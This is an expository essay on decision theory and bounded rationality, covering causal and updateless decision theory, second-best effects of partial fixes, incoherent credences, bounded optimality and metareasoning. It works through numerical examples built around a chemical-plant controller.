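They imagine a causal agent about to play a game against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can change itself before it is copied, it becomes a cooperator, because it expects the copy to cooperate too, giving it 2 instead of 1. If it can change itself only after the copying, it treats the copy's choice as independent of its own. Defecting then seems to gain 1 whatever the copy does, so the agent leaves itself as it is. Its preferences are the same at both times, but its standard for the best act has changed.

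A causal agent would therefore turn itself into one that handles future predictions well but ignores any that depend on an earlier copy of its code. Someone who stole the original code could exploit this. Suppose the thief threatens to release the virus and the agent still has time to commit itself to refusing. Committing would protect it, because the thief could work out from the old code that the agent would commit. But the agent believes it can no longer influence the thief's prediction, and concludes that committing would only stop it from paying when it needs to. In one version, it would pay $49 million to avoid making the commitment.

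This shows that self-improvement need not lead to a good decision procedure. But the agent in the argument follows causal decision theory exactly, which Soares and Fallenstein admit no practical system could do. A system that reasons less uniformly might be open to arguments that a strict causal agent would reject, but it would not necessarily accept the right ones.

### An ideal that nobody has finished

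The formal statement they ask for does not exist yet. One attempt turns updateless decision theory into a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that provably leads to each one, and selects the first policy it finds. In the case of the stolen code, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. The procedure finds a proof that an agent which refuses loses nothing, so it selects refusal. No computer could carry out the whole search, but that is acceptable in a definition.

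The definition fails in much simpler cases. Suppose a program can choose High, Medium or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, but its code always outputs Low. The procedure can prove that the program never chooses Medium. In logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so the procedure can also prove that the program would get 3 if it chose Medium. It may then name Medium as the best choice, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein say that a satisfactory definition needs a better account of what would happen if a program did something it provably does not do. They are not certain such an account exists.

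Soares and Fallenstein also consider what to do if the problem turns out to be too hard. Designers could ask the system itself to work out which decision theory people would have wanted with more time to think. But they would first have to trust the system with that task, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that present theory is good enough even for this. Settling for causal decision theory would also leave work to do, because its usual formal version treats the agent's act as a single, separate item in a model of the world, whereas a real agent consists of transistors that can overheat during heavy computation.

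If they are right that confidence requires a formal statement, and nobody ever finds one, then nobody can have high confidence in a system of this kind. That would be a reason not to build it, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between heuristics.

### Dewey's doubts and systems that came from training

In 2017 Dewey assessed the wider research programme that includes this work on decision theory. He agreed that existing theories did not satisfactorily describe how an AI should decide, and that some plausible design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave the programme, even if it reached maturity, only about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe systems. He lowered this to about 10 per cent because other kinds of safety research might make the programme unnecessary.

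One of his reasons was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system. He also thought that an approximation to the ideal might take too many resources to use, or might lose most of the properties that made the ideal attractive. He thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, partly because such systems could pick up rules of thumb and sanity checks that nobody knows how to formalise.

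Soares replied that he did not expect anyone to prove an advanced system safe line by line. He worried about early design choices that look minor and are hard to undo. He compared them to a decision in the early 1970s about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

Developers have since built highly capable language models by training neural networks, without any formal statement of the best decision. The argument is about what justifies confidence in a system, so this does not refute it. Soares and Fallenstein had already allowed that poorly understood heuristics might be enough to reach superintelligence, and Demski and Garrabrant note that evolution produced human brains without understanding any of this theory. They add that they don't expect real systems to fail by being "bad at counterfactuals",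 and that in most cases they don't directly connect their research problems to particular failures. Their position is therefore hard to support or refute with evidence, because if the theory predicts no particular failures, neither the successes nor the failures of trained systems are much evidence of whether designers need it.

Experiments on language models give some support to a weaker claim, that it helps to define the best decision for the problem at hand. Yamin and colleagues compared small models' choices with a formal standard, the decision threshold, and could therefore show that the models often contradict their own stated probabilities. Without a standard, the researchers could have said only that some choices looked odd. The threshold is elementary and covers problems with two acts and known costs, so it is possible to define the best decision for a particular problem without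 a definition that works in every environment.

### When moving closer to the ideal makes choices worse

Even if designers have the right ideal, making parts of a heuristic more like it can make the heuristic worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their theory of the second best. If one of the conditions for the best result cannot hold, satisfying more of the others does not necessarily improve the result. For example, competition normally serves consumers better than monopoly, but if a monopolist's factory pollutes and nobody can stop the pollution, breaking up the monopoly may increase output, and therefore pollution, and do more harm than good.

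The same thing can happen inside a single agent. In the plant, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99, so the threshold for shutting down is a risk of 0.01. If the true risk is 0.015, the expected cost is 0.985 for shutting down and 1.485 for letting the plant run, so the agent should shut it down.

Suppose an agent estimates every risk at half its true value and the cost of a miss at twice its true value. It believes the risk is 0.0075 and the threshold is 1/199, or about 0.005, so it correctly shuts the plant down. An engineer then corrects the mistaken cost. The agent now compares 0.0075 with 0.01 and lets the plant run, at an extra expected cost of 0.5.

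The table compares the possible repairs. The last column assumes that all true risks between 0 and 2 per cent are equally common.

| Agent | Shuts down if the true risk is above | Average regret per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both faults | 1.005% | less than 0.00001 |
| Only the cost corrected | 2% | 0.25 |
| Only the risk corrected | 0.503% | 0.06 |
| Both corrected | 1% | 0 |

The agent with both faults is almost perfect, and fixing only one of them makes it worse. Correcting the risk first does about a quarter as much harm as correcting the cost first.

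Training that adjusts a system according to its results will favour any combination of faults that leads to good choices, so we shouldn't be surprised by offsetting faults like these. They may stop offsetting each other when conditions change. For example, if a miss and a false alarm both cost 1, the agent with both faults shuts the plant down only when the risk is above two thirds, although the right threshold is one half. The agent is also misleading as an adviser, because an operator who knows the true costs and hears from it that the risk is 0.0075 will let the plant run.

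*What second best epistemology could be* (2026) points out that problems of this kind arise in some settings where agents reason with probabilities, and that "approximating an ideal" is ambiguous. An agent might approximate the ideal by having more parts in common with it, or by making choices whose results are nearly as good. In the table, the agent with both faults has the fewest correct parts but some of the best results. Soares and Fallenstein's advice to approximate the ideal is safe if it refers to results. But it doesn't help an engineer decide which fault to repair first, and if she can repair only one, leaving the system alone may be better.

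### When less incoherent beliefs are better

The same problem arises with beliefs. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and an agent's credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. For example, its credences in a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and its credence in every logical truth must be 1. *Settling the Unsettled* observes that most people would give an unproven mathematical theorem a credence of 0.5, which is incoherent if the theorem is true. According to *Thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, no computable procedure gives 1 to every logical truth and 0 to every contradiction. A system with credences about enough statements will therefore be incoherent somewhere, and its designers need to know whether reducing that incoherence is worthwhile.

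The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that less incoherent credences are generally more accurate and guide action better. Making this precise requires a measure of incoherence, and one such measure uses bets. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and also 0.2 that it will land tails. It will consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for a ticket on tails. If a bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for 40 cents, the agent must pay out $1 however the coin lands, so it loses 60 cents. A set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose, is called a Dutch book. Dividing the 60-cent loss by the total stakes of $2 gives an incoherence of 0.3.

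Another measure is the distance to the nearest coherent credences, which here are 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. If the agent moves straight to them, both measures fall to zero. Its accuracy also improves, however the coin lands. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the credences and the truth (1 for what happens, 0 for what does not), so lower is better. Here it falls from 0.68 to 0.5.

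In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, De Bona and Staffel (2017) prove a more general result that, for suitable pairs of measures, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. They stress that reducing incoherence is not equivalent to improving accuracy, so an arbitrary step towards coherence is not guaranteed to make an agent more accurate. In *Updating incoherent credences* (2021), they address the problem that the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence is undefined for an agent that starts out incoherent. They propose that such an agent should at least avoid any revision plan that would increase its possible sure loss.

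Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, objects that safety from Dutch books is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. A conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent and still choose badly. Konek returns to the agent with credences of 0.2 and 0.2, but now the agent knows that the chance of heads really is 0.2. It has to choose between two bets:

- F pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails
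- G loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails

F is the better bet if the probability of heads is above one third. The true probability is 0.2, so F is worth 3.8 and G is worth 4.6. An agent that acts on its credence of 0.2 in heads correctly picks G. If it changes its credences in heads and tails to 0.5 each, it becomes fully coherent and its Brier score is certain to improve, but it picks F, the worse bet, because its credence in heads is now above one third. It should have kept its credence in heads at 0.2 and raised its credence in tails to 0.8.

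When one kind of error is very costly, the decision threshold is close to 0, and a much smaller correction can lead to a worse decision. Suppose the plant's controller has a credence of 0.004 that there is a hazard, which matches the true risk, and a credence of 0.98 that there is none. These add up to 0.984, so moving to the nearest coherent credences adds 0.008 to each, giving 0.012 and 0.988. The credence in a hazard has tripled and is now above the threshold of 0.01. A controller that acts on it will shut the plant down, at a cost of about 1, when letting the plant run would have had an expected cost of about 0.4. Dividing both credences by their sum would also have made them coherent, but would have left the credence in a hazard at about 0.0041, which is below the threshold.

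Konek thinks that Staffel's approach survives if she measures practical value differently. For each possible choice between two options, he takes the gap between the best available result and the result of the option that the credence recommends. He then averages these gaps, giving more weight to decisions that are more likely or that matter more. He proves that if an agent's credences in a statement and its negation are incoherent, some move towards coherence is certain to reduce this average and increase accuracy, provided that practical value and accuracy are measured in similar enough ways. This condition fails, for example, when one is measured by the logarithmic score and the other by the spherical score, both of which are common. An agent with credences of 0.9 in a statement and 0.2 in its negation then has no move that is certain to improve both. Konek doesn't try to defend the condition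 fully.

Even where the condition holds, the guarantee applies to an average over decisions with many different thresholds. The plant's controller makes the same decision every time, at a threshold of 0.01, so a better average is little use if its credence ends up on the wrong side of that threshold. Moving to the nearest coherent credences is a reasonable default for an agent that knows nothing else. An agent with evidence about the true risk does better to move towards the credences that evidence supports, even when other coherent credences are closer.

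The same caution applies to training a language model to act on its own stated probabilities. Suppose a model reports a hazard risk of 0.5 per cent when the true risk is 2 per cent, and shuts the plant down. The shutdown is inconsistent with the reported risk, but it is the right choice given the true risk. Training that only made the model's actions agree with its reports would lead it to keep the plant running.

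## Bounded optimality as a standard for programs

Making one belief or cost estimate more accurate can lead to a worse decision, which is a reason to judge the whole decision-making program. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, proposed judging programs by bounded optimality, which compares a program with every other program its machine could run. They reached this standard by rejecting three others.

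### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

A perfectly rational agent always takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed so far. It doesn't have to know everything, but it has to choose instantly. Suppose the controller of a chemical plant needs ten minutes to compare the expected costs of shutting down and carrying on, and the reactor can overheat in five. No program on that machine can meet this standard. Similarly, a chess program that searched every line to the end would find the best move in each position, but it would lose on time.

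Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI is an extreme case. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, AIXI considers every computable environment and gives an environment whose program has length ℓ a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). It then follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. The definition leaves out the agent's own computation, although even an environment with a short description can take a huge amount of work to predict.

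Calculative rationality is less demanding. It requires only that the agent eventually return the choice that would have been rational when it started thinking. Real programs can meet this standard, and Russell and Subramanian think most AI research up to then had aimed at it. But a calculatively rational chess program may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move, and the plant's controller could meet the standard even if it recommended a shutdown only after the explosion.

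Metalevel rationality requires an agent to find the best combination of computations and action for each decision, where the computations must select the action. The statistician I. J. Good called this "type II" rationality in 1971 and defined it as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A chess program that met this standard would examine whichever positions lead to the best move within the time limit. But working out which positions to examine also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move. Simple rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead help in practice, but there is no evidence that they are the best rules.

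### The regress of deciding how to decide

Expected utility theory assumes that people act on everything their knowledge implies. In 1967 Leonard Savage pointed out that someone betting on a remote digit of π would therefore have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without leading to paradox.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, illustrates the source of the problem with an agent that can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can't tell by looking whether the number is prime. It could try to find out, but it may not know how long that would take or whether its calculator could do it. It could buy a book of algorithms to help it choose a method, but then it would have to decide whether the book is worth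 the money. An economist could assume that the agent picks the best method at some level, but it is hard to see why it would if it couldn't pick the best act.

Lipman treats the regress as a problem for the economist who builds the model, not for the agent. The economist starts with the possible acts, adds every way of learning more about them, then every way of learning more about those ways, and so on. Lipman proves that this eventually produces a set of options that another round would not change, though it may take infinitely many rounds. The agent then chooses whichever option it perceives as best.

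Limited reasoners can consistently be modeled as choosing optimally by their own perceptions, but this is a poor standard when errors are costly. Lipman accepts that an agent's perceptions may be "highly imperfect, even totally inaccurate". A controller that mistakes a genuine pressure alarm for a sensor fault and lets the plant run is still choosing what it perceives as best.

Philosophers have approached the regress as a question about justification. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* asks what could make it rational to stop at some level, as people do every day. Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (2022) reviews two kinds of answer. One weakens the norms of rationality, and the other counts behaviour as rational if rational deliberation produced it. Thorstad defends a third, which separates judgements about the act from judgements about the deliberation.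 This fits Simon's distinction between a criterion and a procedure.

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by assessing programs. A machine runs its program without first deciding to. If the program spends time choosing what to compute, that time counts against it like any other delay, but the program doesn't have to compute a justification for how it chooses. The designer still has to spend time finding a good program, but may have months to do so, while the controller has only minutes to act.

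A system that redesigns itself while it is working can again face the problem of deciding how to decide with little time. Russell and Subramanian note that a learning agent may have no stable best form if its program is too small for its environment. It would have to keep rewriting itself as its program became obsolete.

### The best program for a given machine

An agent function specifies what an agent does after every possible series of observations, including doing nothing while it thinks. When a machine M runs a program l, the result is one such function, Agent(l, M). The feasible functions are those that some program can produce on that machine:

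Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but feasible only if a program gives that output at the time the function specifies. A perfectly rational agent implements the best of all agent functions, which is usually not feasible.

Bounded optimality picks the best feasible one. Let E be a set of environments, each with a probability p(e), and let U(l, M, e) be the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in environment e. The value of the program is then

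V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(l, M, e),

and a bounded-optimal program is one that makes V as large as possible. The utility function is the designer's, and the program needn't contain it.

A bounded optimal program always exists on a machine with finite memory. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a computer with 8 megabytes, or 2²⁶ bits, which can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Only a small fraction of these programs play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected score under tournament rules.

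The standard is only informative if E contains a wide enough range of cases. If E is a single bet on the billionth digit of π, the best program stores the right digit, although the designer may not know which digit that is. If E contains bets on more digits than the machine can store, the best program has to combine storing, computing and guessing, which is much closer to the problem a real system faces.

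### Choosing a program when the deadline is unknown

In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, a machine has three decision procedures:

- fast, with quality 0.2 and a run time of 2 seconds
- medium, with quality 0.5 and a run time of 5 seconds
- slow, with quality 0.7 and a run time of 7 seconds

Quality is the expected reward from acting on the procedure's answer. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine acts on the best answer it has. Having no answer is worth 0. A program is a list of procedures to run in order.

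If the program runs all three from fastest to slowest, the fast answer is ready at 2 seconds and the medium answer at 7. The slow procedure would finish at 14 seconds, which is always too late. The program is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slow procedure alone has the highest quality but is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases.

The medium procedure alone is also worth 0.25, so in this example the sequence is no better than the best single procedure. They tie because quality is exactly proportional to run time. If the fast procedure had a quality of 0.3, running fast and then medium would be worth 0.30, more than any single procedure. The tie also disappears if having no answer is costly:

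| Program | Chance of having no answer | Value | Value if having no answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20% | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Slow | 70% | 0.21 | −0.49 |
| Fast, then medium | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A rough answer after two seconds adds little on average here, but it becomes valuable if doing nothing could be disastrous.

A program's performance profile is the quality of the best answer it has at each moment. For "fast, then medium", the profile is 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until 7 seconds and 0.5 after that. For medium alone, it is 0 for the first 5 seconds and 0.5 after that. If one program's profile is never below another's, it is at least as good for every distribution of deadlines, so a designer can reject the other program without knowing when deadlines are likely to fall. Here the choice depends on the deadline, because "fast, then medium"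 has the better answer between 2 and 5 seconds and medium alone has the better answer between 5 and 7. Eric Horvitz, who was already using the term "bounded optimality" in 1987, wanted the value of a system's answers to fall continuously as its resources shrink. His *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* calls this graceful degradation.

If the deadline is known in advance, the best program is the best procedure that finishes in time. Running a sequence of procedures helps when the deadline is uncertain. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read the postcode on each letter before the next letter arrives. It could choose from 40 neural networks, whose accuracy rose quickly with run time and then levelled off, or send the letter to a reject bin at once. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about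 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. As arrival times became more variable, the sequence's results hardly changed, and it outperformed the single network.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

It is usually too hard to find the best program for a particular machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal on M in the worst case if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every other program l′ and every complexity n above n₀,

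V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

V* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity n, and kM is a version of M that is k times as fast or has k times as much memory. So, in complex enough environments, the program's worst result on kM is at least as good as any other program's worst result on M. The same k must work for every comparison. An average-case version compares expected values over the whole of E and has no n₀.

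This weaker standard lets a designer build one program for many deadlines. The program runs a series of shorter programs, designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, the best choices for the first four deadlines are nothing, fast, fast and slow. On a machine four times as fast, this program has the fast answer after half a second and the slow answer after 2.75 seconds. Its profile is never below that of "fast, then medium" on the original machine. If each part is exactly optimal for its own deadline, four times the speed is always enough. Rounding a deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time needed, and running all the shorter programs first at most doubles it again.

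But the plant may not have the faster machine. On the original machine, the slow answer would arrive after 11 seconds, too late to help, so the program would be worth 0.16 instead of 0.25. The definition also sets no upper limit on k and guarantees nothing in environments simpler than n₀. Meeting it is better evidence that a design will work well on improved hardware than that a particular controller is safe today.

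### Rare catastrophes and the choice of environments

V is an average, so it weights a rare catastrophe by the probability the designer assigns to it. Suppose the plant's computer has room for one of two programs. The first earns 1 more than the second on a normal day, but does 10,000 worse if a rare valve failure occurs. A designer who thinks the chance of this failure is 1 in 100,000 a day will calculate that the first program is better by about 0.9 a day. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the first program is actually worse by about 9 a day.

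The problem is even worse if the designer leaves the failure out of E altogether. Code that handles the failure then adds nothing to V but uses memory or time that could improve results elsewhere, so the search for the best program will tend to remove it.

Designers could rank programs by their lowest value instead of their average, as the worst-case definition above does, or by Buchak's risk-weighted rule. But these rules have the same problems with programs as with single choices, so bounded optimality doesn't settle how much weight a catastrophe should get.

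### Finding the best program and deciding whether to use it

For the mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian could find the best program because they knew every network's accuracy and run time. An optimal sequence can always run from lowest to highest quality, so there are 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) candidate sequences of the 40 networks. Their algorithm finds the best one without checking them all. But John Binder showed that even for this kind of problem, any algorithm that can only look up the deadline distribution one point at a time can need exponentially many steps.

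Most problems are much less tidy. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) separates the question of which departure from the ideal is best from that of what a computational procedure can implement at all. It cites work by Camara showing that choosing from a very large number of combinations can become tractable when the problem splits into separate parts. A designer who can't split the problem may have no practical way to find the best program, or to recognise it once found.

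Researchers sometimes use a restricted program as a substitute for the boundedly optimal one. In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) compared professional chess players with an engine restricted to roughly human strength, using a much stronger engine to judge the moves of both. They analyzed more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 games. Players who were short of time departed from the restricted engine's choices more often and did worse. But in general, quick decisions went with more departures and better results, which the researchers attribute to intuition and experience. The restricted engine is a useful benchmark, but the players' results suggest that it isn't the best program for a human brain.

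Even the best program may not be good enough to use. Suppose that having no answer has a value of −10 in the earlier example. "Fast, then medium" is still as good as any other list of the three procedures, but its value is now −1.75. If a person could do the job at a value of 0, the operator shouldn't install the machine. Letting the program hand the decision to a person would solve this, much as the reject bin does for unreadable letters, but only if somebody is available in time.

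Regret has the same limitation. A bounded-optimal program has no expected regret relative to the other programs for its machine, even if they all perform badly. Thorstad (2024) distinguishes the view that bounded and ideal rationality are compatible types of assessment from the view that they are rival claims about what rationality is. The first view is more useful to an operator, who needs to know both whether a better program exists for the machine and how far the best one falls short of what the job requires.

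### Information-theoretic bounded rationality

A different approach puts a price on the information an agent uses to choose. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, replace expected utility with a quantity called free energy. If Q(x) is the probability that the agent would choose option x before any deliberation, and P(x) is the probability after it, the agent maximises

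Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first part is expected utility. The second is a penalty for moving away from the initial probabilities, and a larger α makes this penalty smaller. At α = 0 the agent keeps its initial probabilities, and as α grows it approaches perfect rationality.

This leads to a simple procedure in which the agent draws options at random from Q and accepts an option of utility U with probability e^(α(U − 1)), where 1 is the highest possible utility. In one simulation by Ortega and colleagues, the options were a million policies, most of them poor. In that set-up, an agent with α = 10 inspects about 19 policies on average and gets a mean utility of about 0.89. With α = 20 it inspects about 39 and gets about 0.95. The effort would be the same with a billion policies if the proportions of good and bad ones didn't change. The agent can also check whether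 a policy is good enough without looking at the others, whereas it would have to compare them all to know which was best.

Under this rule, large errors are less likely than small ones. If half the options have utility 1 and half have utility 0, the agent picks a bad one about 0.7 per cent of the time with α = 5 and about 0.005 per cent of the time with α = 10. But the chance is never zero. The calculation also assumes that the agent can look up each option's utility quickly and correctly, which the plant's controller can't do.

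The same mathematics can represent different attitudes to risk through a parameter β, which sets how the agent treats uncertain outcomes. At β = 0 the agent averages them, as expected utility does, and as β becomes more negative it approaches maximin. In the earlier example, policy A gains 10 but loses 5,000 one time in 1,000, and policy B always gains 4. A is worth 4.99 at β = 0, about 3.5 at β = −0.0001 and about −129 at β = −0.001, while B stays at 4. Designers still have to choose β, and a small change can reverse the decision.

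Bounded optimality assesses programs on a particular machine, so it counts every delay but seldom leads to a method for finding the best program. The information-theoretic approach gives a method that works for many problems, but its parameter α only roughly represents a real machine's speed and memory.

### Correct behaviour for AI agents

Some recent work builds the cost of thinking into the definition of good behaviour. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) calls a strategy resource-rational if its benefit minus its cost is the highest of any strategy the agent can carry out in its environment. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) develops a framework for problems in which agents choose how much costly thinking to do. It notes that researchers on AI safety have taken up resource rationality because the people AI systems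 should serve have limited cognitive abilities.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (2026) uses the idea to score AI agents. It measures wasted effort by comparing the effort an agent used on a task with the minimum set by an oracle. This can be unfair to a careful agent when errors cause large losses. Suppose a check costs $1 and prevents a $1,000 loss in 1 per cent of tasks. The agent should always run it, because it prevents an average loss of $10 per task. But an oracle that knows the outcome would skip the check in the other 99 per cent, so those checks would count as wasted effort.

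*$R^3$-Bench* (2026) instead gives an agent one fixed budget for several problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, and blocks further computation when the budget runs out. It reports that language models struggle to reason well under these conditions. But the budget is a crude model of a machine, because each command uses one unit no matter how many operations it contains.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a bounded agent by how close it comes to the optimal one, using a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, which is roughly the number of sub-goals the agent can combine. For any goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the optimal agent's chance. If δ is 0.05 and the optimal agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the bounded agent must succeed at least 85.5 per cent of the time. This definition can be used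 without finding the best program for a machine, but it counts a missed delivery and an explosion as equal failures unless the goal itself distinguishes them.

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that we may need to judge an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. On this view, an agent can behave correctly and still fail to reach its goal. Foster also proposes safety envelopes, which are sets of states that an agent must never leave, whatever its goal. Unlike V, an envelope does not discount a catastrophe for being unlikely.

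It may be impossible to prove that an agent that writes its own plans will never produce one that leaves the envelope. Foster therefore recommends enforcing the limits outside the agent, with a smaller trusted mechanism that blocks unsafe actions. For example, a separate circuit in the plant could block any command to open a valve when the pressure is above a certain level. The designers still have to know which states are unsafe, and the circuit has to react in time, but the circuit is much easier to check than the agent's whole program.

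## How much thinking a costly error justifies

Designers can rarely find the best program for a machine, but they can give an agent a rule for deciding, as it works, whether to keep thinking. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out such a rule in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), which treats each step of thinking, or computation, as an action. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the decision, minus the loss from the time and other resources it uses. The agent keeps thinking while some computation has a positive value, and then acts.

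A computation is useful only if it could change the decision. In the chemical plant, the threshold for a shutdown is a risk of 0.01. Suppose the current estimate is 0.3 and a long calculation could move it only to between 0.2 and 0.4. The controller will shut the plant down either way, so the calculation is useless, however bad an explosion would be.

### More samples for a bigger prize

Suppose an agent chooses between two options by taking several samples and following the majority. A sample might be one simulated run, or one of several answers that a language model writes to the same question. Each sample independently favours the right option with probability 0.7. With three samples, the agent is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4 per cent. With five, the probability is 83.7 per cent. If the right choice is worth V and each sample reduces the payoff by 0.05, the net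 value of n samples is V × (chance of being right) − 0.05 × n.

| Prize | Net value of 1 sample | Net value of 3 | Net value of 5 | Best number | Chance of being right at the best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 6.95 | 7.69 | 8.12 | 15 | 95% |
| 100 | 69.95 | 78.25 | 83.44 | 37 | 99.5% |
| 1,000 | 699.95 | 783.85 | 836.67 | 61 | 99.95% |

The stakes are the difference in value between the right and the wrong outcome, so avoiding a loss of 10 justifies as much thinking as gaining 10. Higher stakes justify more thinking, but not in proportion. Raising the stakes from 10 to 1,000 justifies only about four times as many samples, because each further pair of samples improves the decision less than the pair before it.

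An agent that looks only one step ahead stops sampling far too early. A second sample either agrees with the first or produces a tie, which the agent has to break at random, so it is right exactly as often with two samples as with one. The net value of the second sample is therefore −0.05 whatever the prize, and the agent stops after one sample even when 1,000 is at stake. To avoid this error, it has to consider taking at least two more samples together.

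The system can also do better by deciding when to stop based on the samples so far. If it stops as soon as one option is five votes ahead, it is right 98.6 per cent of the time and uses about 12 samples on average, whereas with a fixed 15 samples it is right 95 per cent of the time. It takes more samples when they conflict than when they agree.

This assumes that the samples err independently, but answers from the same language model often don't. In the extreme case, if a model always gets the same 30 per cent of questions wrong, its majority answer is right 70 per cent of the time however many samples it takes. A reading from a second sensor would then help more than any amount of further thinking.

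The same sum can be used to choose between whole procedures when each second of delay reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, c. The agent should run the procedure with the highest q − c × t, where q is its quality and t is the number of seconds it takes. Suppose a fast procedure has a quality of 0.3 and takes 2 seconds, and a slow one has a quality of 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The slow one is better if c is less than 0.08. If the stakes are ten times as high, it is better if c is less than 0.8. Running the fast procedure first would only waste 2 seconds, because no deadline can interrupt the slow one.

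### Time taken from other decisions

Thinking longer about one decision often delays the next. In earlier experiments, people seemed to decide on the basis of only one or a few samples from their beliefs. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues asked how many samples would earn the most over a long series of decisions. They found that many quick decisions can earn more in total than fewer careful ones, even though each quick decision is worse than it could be.

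The example above shows why. Suppose each sample takes one unit of time, carrying out a decision takes another *a* units, and every right choice earns 1. An agent that uses one sample then earns 0.7/(*a* + 1) per unit of time, and an agent that uses three earns 0.784/(*a* + 3). Using one sample is better unless carrying out a decision takes at least about 16 times as long as drawing a sample.

When the only drawback of thinking is lost opportunities, multiplying every prize by ten doesn't change how long an agent should think, because the benefit of thinking and the value of the lost opportunities both grow tenfold. A high-stakes decision therefore deserves more thought only if its stakes are high compared with those of the other decisions the agent could be making.

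Losses from errors change the result. If a wrong choice loses 2, an agent gains an average of 0.1 per decision with one sample and 0.352 with three, so it earns more per unit of time with three samples even if carrying out the decision takes no time. If the first error ends the series, as an irreversible one might, an agent with plenty of time should think much longer. It can expect 2.3 right choices before the first error with one sample per decision, 3.6 with three and 5.1 with five. The case for deciding quickly is therefore strongest when errors are small and the agent can recover from them.

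### Catastrophes that ordinary samples miss

Extra samples help little if they are unlikely to include the outcome that matters. Policy A from the earlier example gains 10 but loses 5,000 one time in 1,000, while policy B always gains 4. An agent that imagines 20 runs of A, drawing each outcome with its true probability, has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no loss, in which case it values A at 10. It would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss.

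In 2018, Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed an alternative called utility-weighted sampling. The agent draws each outcome with probability proportional to p × |u − ū|, where p is the outcome's true probability, u is its utility and ū is the option's average utility. The agent therefore draws extreme outcomes far more often than they occur in reality. To correct for this, it weights each drawn outcome by its true probability divided by the probability of drawing it, and takes the weighted average.

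For policy A, ū is 4.99. The ordinary outcome is drawn in proportion to 0.999 × 5.01 and the disaster in proportion to 0.001 × 5,004.99. Both products are about 5.005, so on average half of the draws are disasters. A set of 20 draws misses the disaster only about once in a million times. Each disaster has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary run 1.998. If ten of the 20 draws are disasters, the weighted average is 4.99, the true value.

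The next table shows how often each method picks the better policy after 20 draws, first when the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 and then when it is 2 in 1,000.

| Chance of disaster | Better policy | Plain sampling picks it | Utility-weighted sampling picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | A | 98% | 59% |
| 2 in 1,000 | B | 4% | 87% |

Plain sampling does well in the first row only because it nearly always misses the disaster, which does not matter there. In the second row, missing it leads to an average regret of 3.9 per decision. Utility-weighted sampling makes more mistakes in the first row, but they are minor, and its average regret is about 0.4 there and 0.5 in the second.

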